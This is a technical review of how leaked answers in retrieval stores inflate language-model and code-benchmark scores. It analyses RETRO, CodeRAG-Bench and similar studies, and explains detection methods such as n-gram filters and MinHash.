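Borgeaud and colleagues plotted the filtered loss for C4, Wikitext103 and the Curation Corpus, a set of article summaries that were not in the store. On C4 and Wikitext103, the loss fell as they admitted chunks with more overlap, and it fell faster with retrieval than without. On the Curation Corpus, RETRO's advantage was small and the same at every overlap limit, as one would expect if there was nothing to copy.

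RETRO still outperformed the model without retrieval at α = 0.125. Borgeaud and colleagues consider a shared run of fewer than 8 tokens too short to count as leakage, and they conclude that RETRO can generalise from retrieved text as well as copy it. They report the same pattern on the Pile, a large collection of text and code from many sources.

Their paper also concludes that only "a modest fraction" of RETRO's gains comes from leakage. That is plausible for the Curation Corpus and the September 2021 articles, where there was little or nothing to leak, but retrieval also helped least on those sets. The conclusion is hard to reconcile with the 66% reduction on Wikitext103.

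### Sorting the gains token by token

A chunk with 8 shared tokens still has 8 tokens that a model could copy. In *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers*, Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues (2023) therefore measured the gains token by token. They built their own version of RETRO, about the size of the original's 425-million-parameter model, with a store of 52 billion tokens, and compared its loss on each token with retrieval on and off.

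They sorted the tokens by n, the length of the matching run that ends at that token. Suppose the retrieved text contains "total += item.price" and the test document continues with "total += item.cost". If the words and symbols are separate tokens and nothing before "total" matches, then "total" has n = 1, "+=" has n = 2, "item" has n = 3 and the dot has n = 4. The word "cost" does not occur in the retrieved text, so it has n = 0. This matching is more direct than r because it uses the neighbours that the model actually received.

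With retrieval, the average loss at n = 5 was 6% of the loss at n = 0. Retrieval slightly increased the total loss on tokens with n = 0 and reduced it on tokens with any overlap, however short. It almost never made a prediction worse when n was 3 or more. Norlund and colleagues conclude that the gains come "almost exclusively" from copying, and that a benefit on chunks with up to 8 shared tokens is therefore not evidence of generalisation.

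Their evidence about where the gains occur is strong, but part of the result follows from their method. They calculate n using the correct token, so whenever n is above zero, the model could have copied that token from the retrieved text. If the model follows the retrieved text and predicts "price" when the correct token is "cost", the error counts under n = 0. The grouping therefore separates successful copying from failed copying.

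Some overlapping tokens are also what a good retrieval system should supply. In one of RETRO's examples, the test document is an article about the 2021 final of Ireland's Gaelic football championship. Retrieval helps the model predict the name of one team, Tyrone, which appears in an article about the 2018 final. The name counts as overlap even though the database did not contain the 2021 article. Counting overlap does not distinguish looking up a name like this from copying a leaked passage.

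The experiment's small scale is another reason for caution. Norlund and colleagues used a store about 2.5% the size of the original and lacked the resources to train a separate model without retrieval. As the baseline, they used their own model with retrieval switched off, which is probably fair, since Borgeaud and colleagues found almost no difference between the two kinds of baseline. Norlund and colleagues suspect that larger models improve mainly on tokens without overlap.

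### Removing overlapping documents from the store

The alternative to filtering the test chunks is to keep the test set fixed and remove documents from the store in stages. Shao, He and colleagues (2024) did this in *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, using MassiveDS, an open store of 1.4 trillion tokens. They tested Llama-2 7B, which was not specially trained to use retrieved text. They placed three retrieved documents in front of a passage and measured the model's perplexity on the next 512 tokens.

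They compared three levels of decontamination:

- No decontamination leaves every document in the store.
- Standard decontamination removes a document if it shares an unbroken run of 32 words with the target text, or if the two are at least 80% similar in their 13-word runs.
- Aggressive decontamination removes a document if it shares a run of just 8 words with the target text.

RETRO's filter used only the similarity rule. Shao and colleagues found that adding the rule about long runs was critical for removing near-identical documents. (One passage in their appendix gives 13 words instead of 32 for the standard filter.)

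Retrieval helped most without decontamination and least with the aggressive filter, but it still helped there. Shao and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from shared wording and some from documents with a similar meaning. With the standard filter, searching the full store reduced perplexity from 4.09 to 3.50 on RedPajama, an open collection of web text, books and code.

Part of the benefit therefore does not depend on long copied passages, as Borgeaud and colleagues had argued. This result comes from a much larger store than Norlund and colleagues had, but it does not refute the token-level finding. A document can pass the aggressive filter and still share many runs of up to seven words with the target, and Norlund and colleagues found gains from much shorter runs. Testing whether the remaining benefit comes from those short runs would require sorting the tokens again after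 the aggressive filter.

Decontamination made little difference on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into a search engine. Shao and colleagues suggest that the store contained fewer copies of those questions. Filtering can therefore change scores a lot on one test and very little on another, even with the same model and store.

Their method also makes such comparisons practical. They searched the full store once, kept the top 1,000 documents for each query, and applied each filter to those documents. This gives nearly the same result as filtering 1.4 trillion tokens and building a new index each time. Together with similar changes elsewhere in the process, this shortcut reduced computation by more than a factor of ten.

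### Why code is especially exposed

Borgeaud and colleagues tested RETRO on 16 parts of the Pile, and retrieval reduced the loss by the largest percentage on code. On GitHub files, the loss fell by 53%, from 0.420 to 0.199 bits per byte. The next largest reduction, 50%, was on Project Gutenberg's out-of-copyright books, which many websites republish. On scientific papers from arXiv, the reduction was 4%. Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters and no retrieval, had a loss of 0.367 on the GitHub files, well above RETRO's, although RETRO has only 7.5 billion parameters.

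Norlund and colleagues found the same pattern in their smaller experiment. Retrieval reduced the loss by 11% overall, with reductions of 3% on Wikipedia and 42% on GitHub. During testing, their store also included the test documents, and they excluded only neighbours from the same document as the current chunk. If each file counts as a document, retrieval could still return other files from the same project.

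In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) built a search index for very large text collections and reported a direct count of copied documents. Before testing on the Pile, they removed every document in which at least 80% of the 13-token runs appeared in the Pile's validation or test sets.

| Collection | Documents | Removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama: GitHub | 28.8 million | 614,259 | 2.1% |
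| RedPajama: C4 | 364.9 million | 53,195 | 0.015% |
| The Pile's training set: GitHub | 18.0 million | 961,726 | 5.3% |
| The Pile's training set: all sources | 210.6 million | 1,296,376 | 0.6% |

In RedPajama, the filter removed GitHub files at roughly 150 times the rate of C4 pages. GitHub accounted for about 3% of the documents and 84% of the removals. (The filter removed nothing at all from another 476 million web pages in RedPajama, which is surprising because C4 comes from the same kind of web crawl. The comparison with C4 is therefore safer than one with all web text.)

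The 2.1% is a share of the store, so it is a poor measure of how many test items have a copy there. One copied file is enough to expose a test item, and further copies of the same file expose no more items. Many of the removed files are probably copies of a few popular libraries, since programmers often include a library's source code in their own projects.

Some of the overlap in code also does nothing to help solve a programming problem. A licence notice at the top of a file, for example, may have an overlap of 1 and be very easy to predict. Import statements and automatically generated code can also be easy to predict without revealing a solution, so a 53% reduction in loss does not mean that half of a coding benchmark's solutions have leaked.

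These filters can also miss leaked solutions because they compare whole documents. A 300-line file that contains a benchmark's ten-line target will usually pass. The overlap score r compares short chunks, so it is better at finding a copied function, but it requires an unbroken match. In REDCODER's video-library example, each changed name would end the matching run, so r could be low even though the retrieved function revealed nearly all of the target.

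### Overlap during training

A model's gain from overlap at test time also depends on how much overlap there was in its training. In *Studying the Role of Input-Neighbor Overlap in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Training Efficiency*, Doostmohammadi and Kuhlmann (2025) added RETRO's retrieval components to a GPT model with 345 million parameters. They trained ten versions, each with a different limit on how many of a chunk's 64 tokens could also appear in a neighbour, and tested all ten with unfiltered neighbours. The limit counts shared tokens wherever they occur, so 32 shared tokens are not equivalent to an r of 0.5.

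Raising the overlap limit made almost no difference until it passed about 32 tokens. Models trained with lower limits hardly learned to use retrieval, and their perplexity never fell much below 10. Models trained with higher limits eventually reached a perplexity of about 5.6, and they reached it sooner the higher the limit was.

Doostmohammadi and Kuhlmann then deliberately added overlap by replacing one of the four retrieved chunks with a paraphrase of the chunk the model had just read. The paraphrase did not reveal the text the model had to predict. The models needed about 40% less training to reach their best performance, although their best perplexity was slightly worse, at 6.1.

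Two models can therefore show very different inflation with the same store. A model trained on examples with little overlap may ignore a leaked solution that another model would copy. Inflation could then be low because the model uses retrieval poorly, even though the store is full of answers. A filter meant to keep targets out of a code generator's training examples might also leave the generator unable to use retrieved code at all if it removes everything similar. Doostmohammadi and Kuhlmann tested only one small model and did not train it on a coding task, so the threshold of 32 tokens may not hold for other models or for code generation.

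### From prediction loss to working code

A model can have a very low loss on a function and still write a version that fails. When researchers measure loss, the model predicts each token after seeing the correct earlier ones. Suppose it predicts 63 tokens of a 64-token function with near certainty, but gives the remaining token, a comparison sign, a probability of 5%. The total loss is about 4.3 bits, which for a 200-byte function is 0.02 bits per byte, a tenth of RETRO's loss on GitHub. But if the model writes the function itself and picks the most likely token each time, it chooses the wrong comparison sign, and the program probably fails its tests.

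Liu and colleagues showed a similar gap with a predictor that only copies. It finds the longest ending of the current text that also occurs in a reference collection, and predicts the token that followed it there. Combining this predictor with Llama-2 70B reduced the model's perplexity on the Pile's test set from 4.65 to 3.95, even after decontamination. But in preliminary experiments, they found that such a combination might not help with writing open-ended text and could even harm it, because the predictor sometimes inserted irrelevant tokens.

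Loss can still indicate how well a model does on other tasks. In Doostmohammadi and Kuhlmann's experiments, the models that had learned to use retrieval also answered more Natural Questions correctly, roughly 11% against 5% for the models that hadn't. But the model can often copy a short factual answer from the retrieved text, which makes the task more like text prediction than programming.

To apply the graded method to pass@1, an evaluator could calculate the overlap between each reference solution and the retrieval database, group the problems by overlap, and compare pass rates with and without retrieval in each group. The results would be imprecise on a small benchmark. HumanEval has 164 problems, so four equal groups would contain 41 each, and a single problem would change a group's score by 2.4 percentage points.

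## CodeRAG-Bench: a store that includes the benchmark's own solutions

CodeRAG-Bench, which Wang and colleagues published in 2024 and revised in 2025, runs the code that a model writes. It therefore gives a more direct measure of how much an answer in the store raises a coding score than REDCODER's text comparisons or RETRO's prediction losses do. Its tables appear to include a target-present and a target-absent run of the same model on HumanEval, although Wang and colleagues don't present the two runs as a pair.

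### What counts as gold

The benchmark combines eight existing Python datasets. HumanEval, MBPP and LiveCodeBench contain short programming problems, and those in LiveCodeBench appeared online after the tested models' training cutoffs. DS-1000 and ODEX require using software libraries. In RepoEval, a model must write a function missing from a repository, and in SWE-bench Lite, it must fix 300 real GitHub issues. The eighth dataset is the CodeSearchNet search task, which involves no code writing.

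The store has five sources: 1,100 programming solutions, 79,400 online tutorials, 34,000 pages of library documentation, 23.5 million posts from the question-and-answer site StackOverflow, and 1.7 million GitHub files. The solutions make up about 0.004% of the documents. This small share doesn't keep them from being retrieved, because a retriever looks for the best match regardless of how many other documents there are.

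Each dataset except LiveCodeBench has gold documents, but what they contain varies widely.

| Test set | Problems | Gold document | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | The problem joined to its solution | The answer |
| MBPP | 500 | The problem joined to its solution | The answer |
| DS-1000 | 1,000 | Documentation for the library functions used | Which functions to call |
| ODEX | 945 | Documentation for the library functions used | Which functions to call |
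| RepoEval | 373 | 20-line snippets of the missing function | All or part of the answer |
| SWE-bench Lite | 300 | The files that the developers edited | Where to make the fix |

One HumanEval problem asks for the decimal part of a positive number. The query consists of the function's first line, a description and an example. The gold document is the same text plus a line that returns the remainder after dividing by 1. BM25's perfect ranking on HumanEval is therefore easy to achieve, since it only has to match each problem with a document that repeats the problem's text.

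In ODEX, by contrast, one request is to send HTTP headers to a client, and the gold document is the Python manual's entry for the function that sends data over a network connection. The model still has to write the call, but the entry is a hint about which function to use. Wang and colleagues chose the gold documents by extracting the function names from each reference solution, looking up their documentation and removing incorrect matches by hand. A programmer with only the request wouldn't know which of 34,000 pages to read.

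Wang and colleagues use the gold documents to estimate how well a system could do with an ideal retriever. On DS-1000, this measures how much the right manual pages help, which is very little. StarCoder2-7B rises from 29.2% to 30.0%, and GPT-4o falls from 52.7% to 51.2%. On HumanEval, the ideal retriever supplies the answer, so StarCoder2's gain of 62.8 points measures copying. Averaging the results from the two benchmarks would produce a number with no clear meaning.

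### StarCoder2 with and without the answers

Four of StarCoder2-7B's HumanEval scores, from three different tables, belong side by side.

| Documents in the prompt | Pass@1 (%) | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 52 |
| BM25's results, answers excluded | 43.9 | 72 |
| The gold document | 94.5 | 155 |
| BM25's results from the programming solutions, open retrieval | 97.6 | 160 |

In the "open retrieval" experiments, the system could search any of the five sources, not only the one that holds the gold documents. If the answers were still in the store for those experiments, the inflation is 53.7 points (97.6 − 43.9), or 88 problems. That is about four fifths of the 65.9 points that retrieval seems to add.

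Wang and colleagues write that they excluded the answers to HumanEval and MBPP in their main retrieval experiments. They don't say in the main text or the appendix what they did for open retrieval, so the presence of the answers there is an inference, though a strong one. The model, retriever and document source were the same in both runs. The only other difference they describe is that open retrieval used just the first 500 tokens of each document, which should leave most solutions whole because they average fewer than 200. With the answers excluded, the remaining solutions raised the score only to 43.9%, so they can't account for the 97.6% in open retrieval.

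Two details complicate this. In the first version of the paper, Wang and colleagues state in a footnote to their general setup that they removed the solutions from the retrieved documents "to avoid disclosing the answer during generation". If the footnote also covered open retrieval, the 97.6% would be very hard to explain. The second detail is that StarCoder2 scores only 67.1% with the dense retriever GIST-large, even though GIST-large, like BM25, ranks the correct solution first for every HumanEval problem. Wang and colleagues don't comment on the difference. StarCoder2 scores 38.7% with GIST-large when the answers are excluded, so 67.1% would fit a run in which the answer reached the model about half the time.

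LiveCodeBench is a useful control because Wang and colleagues did not have its solutions, so they let the models search the HumanEval and MBPP solutions instead. Retrieval from this same store changed LiveCodeBench scores little. StarCoder2 scored 1.5% without retrieval and between 0.3% and 1.5% with it. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 35.3% without retrieval and between 33.5% and 35.8% with it. The largest improvement was 3.3 points, for DeepSeekCoder-7B.

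StarCoder2's 12.2-point gain on HumanEval with the answers excluded was also unusual. With BM25's results, DeepSeekCoder-7B fell from 70.1% to 68.9%, and GPT-3.5-turbo rose from 72.6% to 73.2%, a gain of one problem. Solutions to other problems evidently do little to help a model that can already solve most of the set.

### Choosing from a mixture

Wang and colleagues also gave the models the top document from each of the five sources together. StarCoder2 did as well with this mixture as with the gold document. The researchers took this to suggest that StarCoder2 can "discern and integrate the most useful content" from mixed texts.

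The way they built the mixture suggests a simpler explanation. It takes one document from each source, so it always includes a programming solution, and for HumanEval the top solution is the answer. With either BM25 or OpenAI's retriever, StarCoder2 scored 97.6% both on the programming solutions alone and on the mixture. With GIST-large, it scored 67.1% on the solutions alone and 69.1% on the mixture. None of the other four sources raised its score above 36.0% with any retriever. So the mixture's score almost certainly comes from the solution, and the model only had to identify which of the five documents opened with the text of the problem it was solving.

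Picking the solution out of a mixture of documents is a much narrower skill than combining useful material from several of them, but some stronger models were worse at it. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 95.7% with the programming solutions alone and 86.6% with the mixture, solving 15 fewer problems.

The results on ODEX are a better test of the broader claim, because the programming solutions were written for other problems. With each of the three retrievers, StarCoder2 scored lower with the mixture than with the best single source. GPT-4o scored 44.6% without documents, 49.2% with programming solutions and 39.6% with the mixture. On RepoEval, both models also scored lower with a mixture of the five outside sources than without retrieval. GPT-4o scored 62.2% with only code from the local repository, and 54.2% with that code and the outside sources.

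Wang and colleagues write on their project website that searching a larger, more diverse store can bring significant gains in many coding tasks, even for GPT-4. For the mixture of all five sources, their tables support this only on HumanEval.

Individual sources sometimes helped without supplying the answer. One ODEX problem asks for code that splits a string with a regular expression, a pattern for matching text. The retriever found a solution to a different problem, which used a regular expression to insert spaces before capital letters, and the model then wrote a correct split. Retrieval misled the model in another case, where the task was to find the values that two data series, s1 and s2, have in common. The retriever returned documentation for an image-processing function whose arguments are also called s1 and s2, and the model called that function. Wang and colleagues found this kind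 of copying in many of the failures they read. Some models overwrote the function they were supposed to complete with one from the retrieved documents.

### Posts and tutorials about the same problem

Excluding the 164 HumanEval solutions doesn't remove every answer. Wang and colleagues read the retrieved documents and found that many StackOverflow posts and tutorials dealt with the same programming problem as the test item. These documents had code and detailed explanations, and the researchers write that they "could hint or disclose the answer".

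This is somewhat surprising, because Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval's problems by hand to avoid existing solutions. But a newly written problem can still pose a familiar exercise, such as extracting the decimal part of a number, which many people have already asked how to do.

The effect on StarCoder2's score was small. StackOverflow posts raised it from 31.7% to between 32.3% and 36.0%, depending on the retriever, a gain of one to seven problems. The paper's text gives the smallest gain as 1.8 points, but its table gives 0.6. Tutorials raised the score to 34.8% with GIST-large and lowered it with the other two retrievers.

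These scores don't reliably indicate how many answers the posts contain. Wang and colleagues did not count the matching posts or rerun the test without them. The cut at 500 tokens may also have removed some answers, since posts begin with the question and often give the code later. Longer prompts can also harm StarCoder2 regardless of their content. Its score fell to 6.7% when it was given the full text of the retrieved tutorials. A few useful posts could therefore raise the score on some problems while irrelevant ones lowered it on others. Separating these effects would require a near-duplicate search that can match the same exercise in different words.

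### GPT-4o's low baseline

GPT-4o scored 75.6% on HumanEval without documents and 94.5% when it could search the programming solutions. The answers probably don't account for the whole 18.9-point gain, because GPT-4o also reached 90.9% with library documentation. That documentation is unlikely to contain solutions to HumanEval's problems, which mostly require Python's built-in operations.

Documentation didn't have this effect on the other models. With the same retriever, StarCoder2 fell from 31.7% to 24.4%. Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro also did worse, but Claude 3 Sonnet gained 3 points. The most likely explanation is that GPT-4o's score of 75.6% understates what it could do without retrieval.

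Results from another paper also support this. *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (2024) reports HumanEval scores without retrieval of 81.1% for an open model with 16 billion parameters and 90.2% for a larger one. GPT-4o was among the strongest models of that year, so it would be odd for it to score more than 5 points below the smaller model.

The prompt could be responsible. To keep the comparison fair, Wang and colleagues gave every model the problem text without instructions. A chat model may answer such a prompt in a form that the test program can't run, and extra documents may happen to change that form. In the appendix, Wang and colleagues compare their baselines for several open models with published scores and explain the differences, but they don't do this for GPT-4o.

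The 75.6% score may also be mislabelled. The first version of the paper lists it under "GPT-4" in one table and "GPT-4o" in another. In the revised version, every table that includes the score lists it under "GPT-4o". If the score came from the older GPT-4 and the retrieval results came from GPT-4o, part of the apparent gain from retrieval is due to the change of model.

If the documentation score of 90.9% is closer to GPT-4o's real baseline, the answers added about 3.6 points, or six problems. Leakage would then explain roughly a fifth of GPT-4o's apparent gain, compared with four fifths of StarCoder2's. This fits the formula h(c − b), which gives a smaller leakage gain when b is high. GPT-4o's true lead over StarCoder2 without retrieval would also probably be nearer 59 points than the 44 in the table, so giving both models the answers would have hidden an even larger difference in ability.

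### When retrieval beats the gold document

On MBPP, StarCoder2 scored 34.8% when given the gold document, which contains the answer. It scored between 50.4% and 53.4% when given retrieved documents that excluded the answer, which Wang and colleagues had filtered out. Leakage can't explain this difference, since it would make the score with the gold document higher than the others.

The retrieved documents probably helped by showing the model what an answer should look like. Each one pairs a short problem with its solution, so five of them serve as worked examples. StarCoder2-7B is a base model, trained to continue text rather than follow instructions, and such models often need examples to produce an answer in the right form. Wang and colleagues gave it no other examples. They note in the appendix that the developers of CodeLlama and DeepSeekCoder reported higher MBPP scores with examples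 in the prompt.

StarCoder2's baseline on MBPP also looks wrong, and it is 10.4% in one table but 2.4% in another. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) reports that the family's 15-billion-parameter model outperforms CodeLlama-34B on MBPP, and CodeLlama-34B scores 51.2% in CodeRAG-Bench without retrieval. The 7-billion-parameter model tested here is weaker, but probably not by 40 points. Most of its rise to 50% or more with retrieval is therefore likely because the baseline prompt didn't suit the model.

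Having the answer helped other models on MBPP by very different amounts. With the gold document, DeepSeekCoder-33B rose from 61.0% to 92.2%, while GPT-4o rose only from 79.4% to 81.4%. GPT-4o still failed nearly a fifth of the problems with a solution in its prompt, and Wang and colleagues don't explain why. The inflation on MBPP can't be calculated from these tables, because they don't include a run with the same prompts that retrieves from a store containing the solutions.

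The documents retrieved for RepoEval probably included the answer. Wang and colleagues mention excluding answers only for the basic programming problems. They also report a ranking score of 93.0 out of 100 for OpenAI's retriever on RepoEval, where the correct result is a snippet of the missing function. In the first version, they add that "some files do not include solutions", which implies that others do. StarCoder2 scored 26.5% without documents, 42.0% with the gold snippets and 51.2% with code that OpenAI's retriever found in the repository. Adding a reranker, a second model that reorders the results, raised this to 53.9%.

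The retrieved code could then have outperformed the gold snippets because it included the answer along with useful context, such as definitions of other functions and examples of their use. It may also have included more of the answer, since a function longer than 20 lines doesn't fit in one snippet. Leakage could account for much of the gain over 26.5%, but it can't by itself explain why retrieval outperformed a prompt that also contained the answer. Measuring how much of the gain came from leakage would require removing the missing function from the index and rerunning the test.

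Either way, performance with a gold document is not an upper limit, despite the name. *Agent Retrieval Bench* states this limitation of its own labels. Each label has evidence linking it to real development work, but other useful files may be unlabelled.

### The SWE-bench column

GPT-4o's score on SWE-bench Lite rose from 2.3% without documents to 30.7% with the gold files. This was its largest gain from gold documents, and probably the one least due to copying. A model can't repair files it has never seen, so a baseline near zero is expected. The gold files supply the code that needs changing, so the model doesn't have to find it, which is a large part of the work in a real repository. With files chosen by a retriever, GPT-4o's best score was 21.7%, so being told which files to edit was worth another 9 points.

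This assumes that the files were unrepaired. Wang and colleagues write that they took the gold documents for both repository tasks from "completed local repositories". For RepoEval, "completed" must mean that the missing function was in place. If for SWE-bench it means that the fix was in place, the gold files contained the answer, and the low score might only reflect the difficulty of writing a patch for code that was already fixed.

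The size of the gain is also uncertain because the GPT-4 baseline may not have been rerun. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4 scored 2.3% both with and without the gold files. For the revised version, Wang and colleagues adopted a procedure that generates 21 candidate fixes and selects one by majority vote, and they note that GPT-4o stays at around 1 to 2% without such methods. The score with gold files rose to 30.7%, while the score without them stayed at 2.3%. Some of the open models' baselines did change between versions, so they may have rerun the GPT-4 baseline too. If they didn't, the 28.4-point gain combines the effect of the files with the effect of the new procedure.

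The revised paper also highlights a gain of 6.9 points for GPT-4o, from 20.7% to 27.6%, on ODEX-hard, a subset of ODEX that uses the 20 least common libraries. The gold documents there are manual pages, so this is the legitimate kind of benefit the benchmark was designed to find. However, every score on ODEX-hard is a multiple of 1/29, which suggests that the subset has only 29 problems. The gain would then be two problems.

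### Later uses of the store and the design

The five sources are available to download, and the CodeRAG-Bench collection on Hugging Face lists about 1,130 programming solutions. HumanEval's 164 problems and MBPP's full set of 974 total 1,138, so the solutions file very likely contains the answers to both test sets. Anyone who indexes it and then tests a model on HumanEval will get a target-present score unless they remove the answers first. The collection also has only 1.97 million StackOverflow posts, while the paper describes 23.5 million, so a new experiment with it won't use exactly the same store as the original.

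Using the solutions to test code search avoids the problem, because the target of a search has to be in the store. In HAKARI-Bench's *NanoCodeRAG / NanoCodeRAGProgrammingSolutions*, a retriever must find the code that implements a short description. The documents contain the solution code without the problem's text, and HAKARI-Bench notes that this makes them much harder for keyword search to find. The near-perfect rankings in CodeRAG-Bench thus depend a good deal on joining each solution to its problem.

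*Not All RAGs Are Created Equal* (2026) uses a new store with its own five sources. They include problems and solutions from LeetCode, a programming site, and CodeContests, a dataset of competition problems, and functions with descriptions from CodeSearchNet. In one test, models summarise the 100 longest Python functions in the CodeXGLUE set, which also comes from CodeSearchNet. Because of this shared source, the test functions need to be removed from the store. When Parvez and colleagues left the target descriptions in a store of this kind, REDCODER's BLEU score on Python summaries more than doubled.

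Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Meet API Documentation*, provide the clearest evidence of how the gold-document design can affect a study's conclusions. They tested whether documentation helps models use four less common Python libraries, and which part of the documentation matters most. For each of 1,017 library functions, they took a code example from its manual page, removed the line that calls the function, and asked the model to restore it. In one task, the model is given two lists of numbers and their expected sum, and has to write the call that adds them.

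For most of the study, the manual page in the store still contained the complete example, including the missing line. Chen and colleagues disclose this, saying they followed CodeRAG-Bench in exploring the upper limit of retrieval. With five retrieved pages, the average pass rate rose by between 83% and 220%, depending on the library. When they deleted the code examples from the pages, the pass rate of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, one of the stronger models, fell from 66–82% to 22–39%. They conclude that example code contributes more than descriptions or parameter lists.

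But the example was also the answer, and it made the page easier to find because the query consisted largely of the example's opening lines. Without the examples, each of the three retrievers found the right page among its top five results in at most 33% of tasks.

CodeRAG-Bench then reports a test without the leak, on 133 functions from one library, Ivy, whose manual had more than one example for each function. The model received the correct manual page directly, and the page showed a different example from the one in the task.

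| Model | No page (%) | Page with a different example (%) | Page without examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 55.6 | 83.5 | 84.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.6 | 79.0 | 82.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 40.6 | 69.2 | 79.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 44.4 | 66.2 | 78.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 57.9 | 85.0 | 83.5 |

Documentation still raised every model's score, by 22 to 35 points, so most of its value here doesn't depend on finding the answer. But the examples now lowered the scores of four of the five models. Chen and colleagues found that the models often copied details from the example that didn't suit the task. For instance, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B copied the setting "VALID" where the task needed "SAME", and corrected the mistake when the page had four more examples that used both settings. The one model whose score didn't fall was trained to reason at length before answering,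 and could adapt an example to a new task.

Ivy may not be typical, because its functions resemble those of well-known libraries and removing the examples also did less harm there in the earlier runs. Still, a developer relying on the target-present results would put code examples first when preparing documentation for a model, while the target-absent results suggest that a single example can do more harm than good.

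## Copies, rewrites and translations of the target: how to find them

Wang and colleagues could exclude HumanEval's solutions from their main CodeRAG-Bench runs because they had created those documents themselves, but StackOverflow posts about the same problems stayed in the database. Deleting the exact target can also leave behind renamed copies, rewrites and translations into other programming languages.

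Allamanis measured how much near-duplicates distort results by scoring each model on test files with and without near-duplicates of its training files. A small model that predicts the next token of JavaScript code was 55.1% accurate with the near-duplicates and 49.1% without them. On names alone, its accuracy fell from 17.7% to 8.6%. The score of a tool that recovers variable names fell from 55.0% to 34.4%, while a model that writes documentation lost only 1.5 BLEU points. The distortion grew with model capacity, so near-duplicates can bias comparisons in favor of larger models.

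Allamanis recommends including a baseline that only looks up the most similar known example. If that baseline does very well, the data may contain duplicates. REDCODER included a baseline of this kind, which returned the top retrieved function unchanged.

Allamanis's study and most of the near-duplicate detection research described below are about training data. The detectors work the same way on a retrieval store, but the duplication rates apply only to the training sets.

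### A worked example

Suppose a test item asks for the sum of the even numbers in a list, and this is the target:

```python
def sum_even(nums):
    total = 0
    for n in nums:
        if n % 2 == 0:
            total += n
    return total
```

The store contains a copy with every name changed:

```python
def f(xs):
    t = 0
    for x in xs:
        if x % 2 == 0:
            t += x
    return t
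```

It also contains a Java translation:

```java
static int sumEven(int[] nums) {
    int total = 0;
    for (int n : nums) {
        if (n % 2 == 0) {
            total += n;
        }
    }
    return total;
}
```

Finally, it contains `sum_odd`, which is the target with a different function name and `n % 2 == 1` in place of `n % 2 == 0`. It fails the item's tests, but a model could fix it by changing one digit.

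### Hashes and shared runs of tokens

The strictest detector removes comments, puts the code into a standard layout and computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any character changes. It almost never gives a false alarm, but it catches only copies that differ in comments or spacing. It misses copies with renamed identifiers and translations into other programming languages.

*Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing* (2026) hashes whole source files, which finds a copied file in any repository. But a whole-file hash misses a function pasted into a different file, so an evaluator looking for copied functions has to split the files first.

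A looser detector searches for shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens, with n commonly between 8 and 15. In the worked example, the longest run shared with the target is five tokens for both the renamed copy (`% 2 == 0 :`) and the translation, but 17 for `sum_odd`, which fails the tests. A 13-token filter would therefore delete `sum_odd` and keep both working solutions. RETRO's overlap score has the same weakness.

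Some filters count the shared n-grams instead of deleting a document for a single match. *daVinci-Dev* (2026) joins each HumanEval problem to its solution, lists the 13-grams in the combined text, and calculates the share of them that a training document contains:

leakage ratio = |Gₑ ∩ Gₓ| / |Gₑ|

where Gₑ is the set of 13-grams in the test item and Gₓ is the set in the document.

Joining the problem and solution before measuring overlap can hide a leaked answer. An 80-token problem joined to a 20-token solution has 88 13-grams if none repeats. A document with only the problem contains 68 of them and scores 77%. A document with only the solution contains 8 and scores 9%, even though it is the one that would leak the answer from a retrieval store. The solution therefore needs its own score.

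*K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, gives rare 8-grams more weight than common ones and requires closer matches for short test items than for long ones. The developers searched their training data for text from 208 benchmarks and removed at most 0.026% of the documents in any one part of the data. Most of the removed matches were near-exact copies. An n-gram search is good at finding such copies but can miss rewrites, so the low removal rate doesn't show that rewrites were rare.

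### Jaccard similarity and MinHash

Jaccard similarity compares two documents as sets, so it doesn't need a long unbroken match. The detector cuts each document into shingles, which are short overlapping runs of tokens, and computes

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

the number of shingles that the documents share, divided by the number that occur in either.

Ignoring line breaks and indentation, the target has 26 tokens and so 24 three-token shingles. An exact copy has the same 24, so J is 1. The renamed copy also has 24, but only the four that contain no names match: `= 0 for`, `% 2 ==`, `2 == 0` and `== 0 :`, so J falls to 4/44, or 0.09.

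Replacing every name in both functions with the same placeholder brings J back to 1. It barely changes J for the Java translation, which is 5/58 (0.09) with the original names, because Java's brackets, semicolons and type declarations break up the shingles. Placeholders also raise J for `sum_odd` from 19/29 (0.66) to 21/27 (0.78).

Computing J for every pair of documents takes too long for a large store. MinHash is faster because it replaces each document's set of shingles with a list of numbers. A hash function turns every shingle into an effectively random number, and MinHash keeps the smallest one for each document. Two documents have the same smallest number with probability J, because every shingle in their union is equally likely to have the union's smallest number, and the documents' minimums match only if both contain that shingle. With 128 different hash functions, the share of the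 128 minimums that match is an estimate of J.

Locality-sensitive hashing then picks out the pairs worth comparing. It divides each list into B bands of R numbers and selects a pair only if the two lists agree on every number in at least one band. The probability of that is

1 − (1 − J^R)^B

With 16 bands of 8 numbers each, the chance that a pair comes up for comparison is more than 99.9% for J = 0.9, 61% for J = 0.7 and 6% for J = 0.5. A pair with J = 0.09, like the target and its renamed copy, would almost never be compared.

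Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues (2025), in *LessLeak-Bench*, used this method to compare 83 software engineering benchmarks with the training data of StarCoder, an open code model. They searched 1.7 trillion pairs, using two-token shingles and a threshold of 0.7. Two programmers then independently labelled each flagged pair, and a third settled disagreements.

Only 1,950 of the 6,691 pairs that MinHash flagged, or 29%, were real duplicates. The rate varied widely between benchmarks. For QuixBugs, a set of 40 small faulty programs, all 84 flagged pairs were real duplicates because the training data included a copy of the benchmark's repository. For one Java code-review benchmark, none of the 1,330 flagged pairs was. An evaluator who deletes everything MinHash flags can therefore remove a lot of unrelated material.

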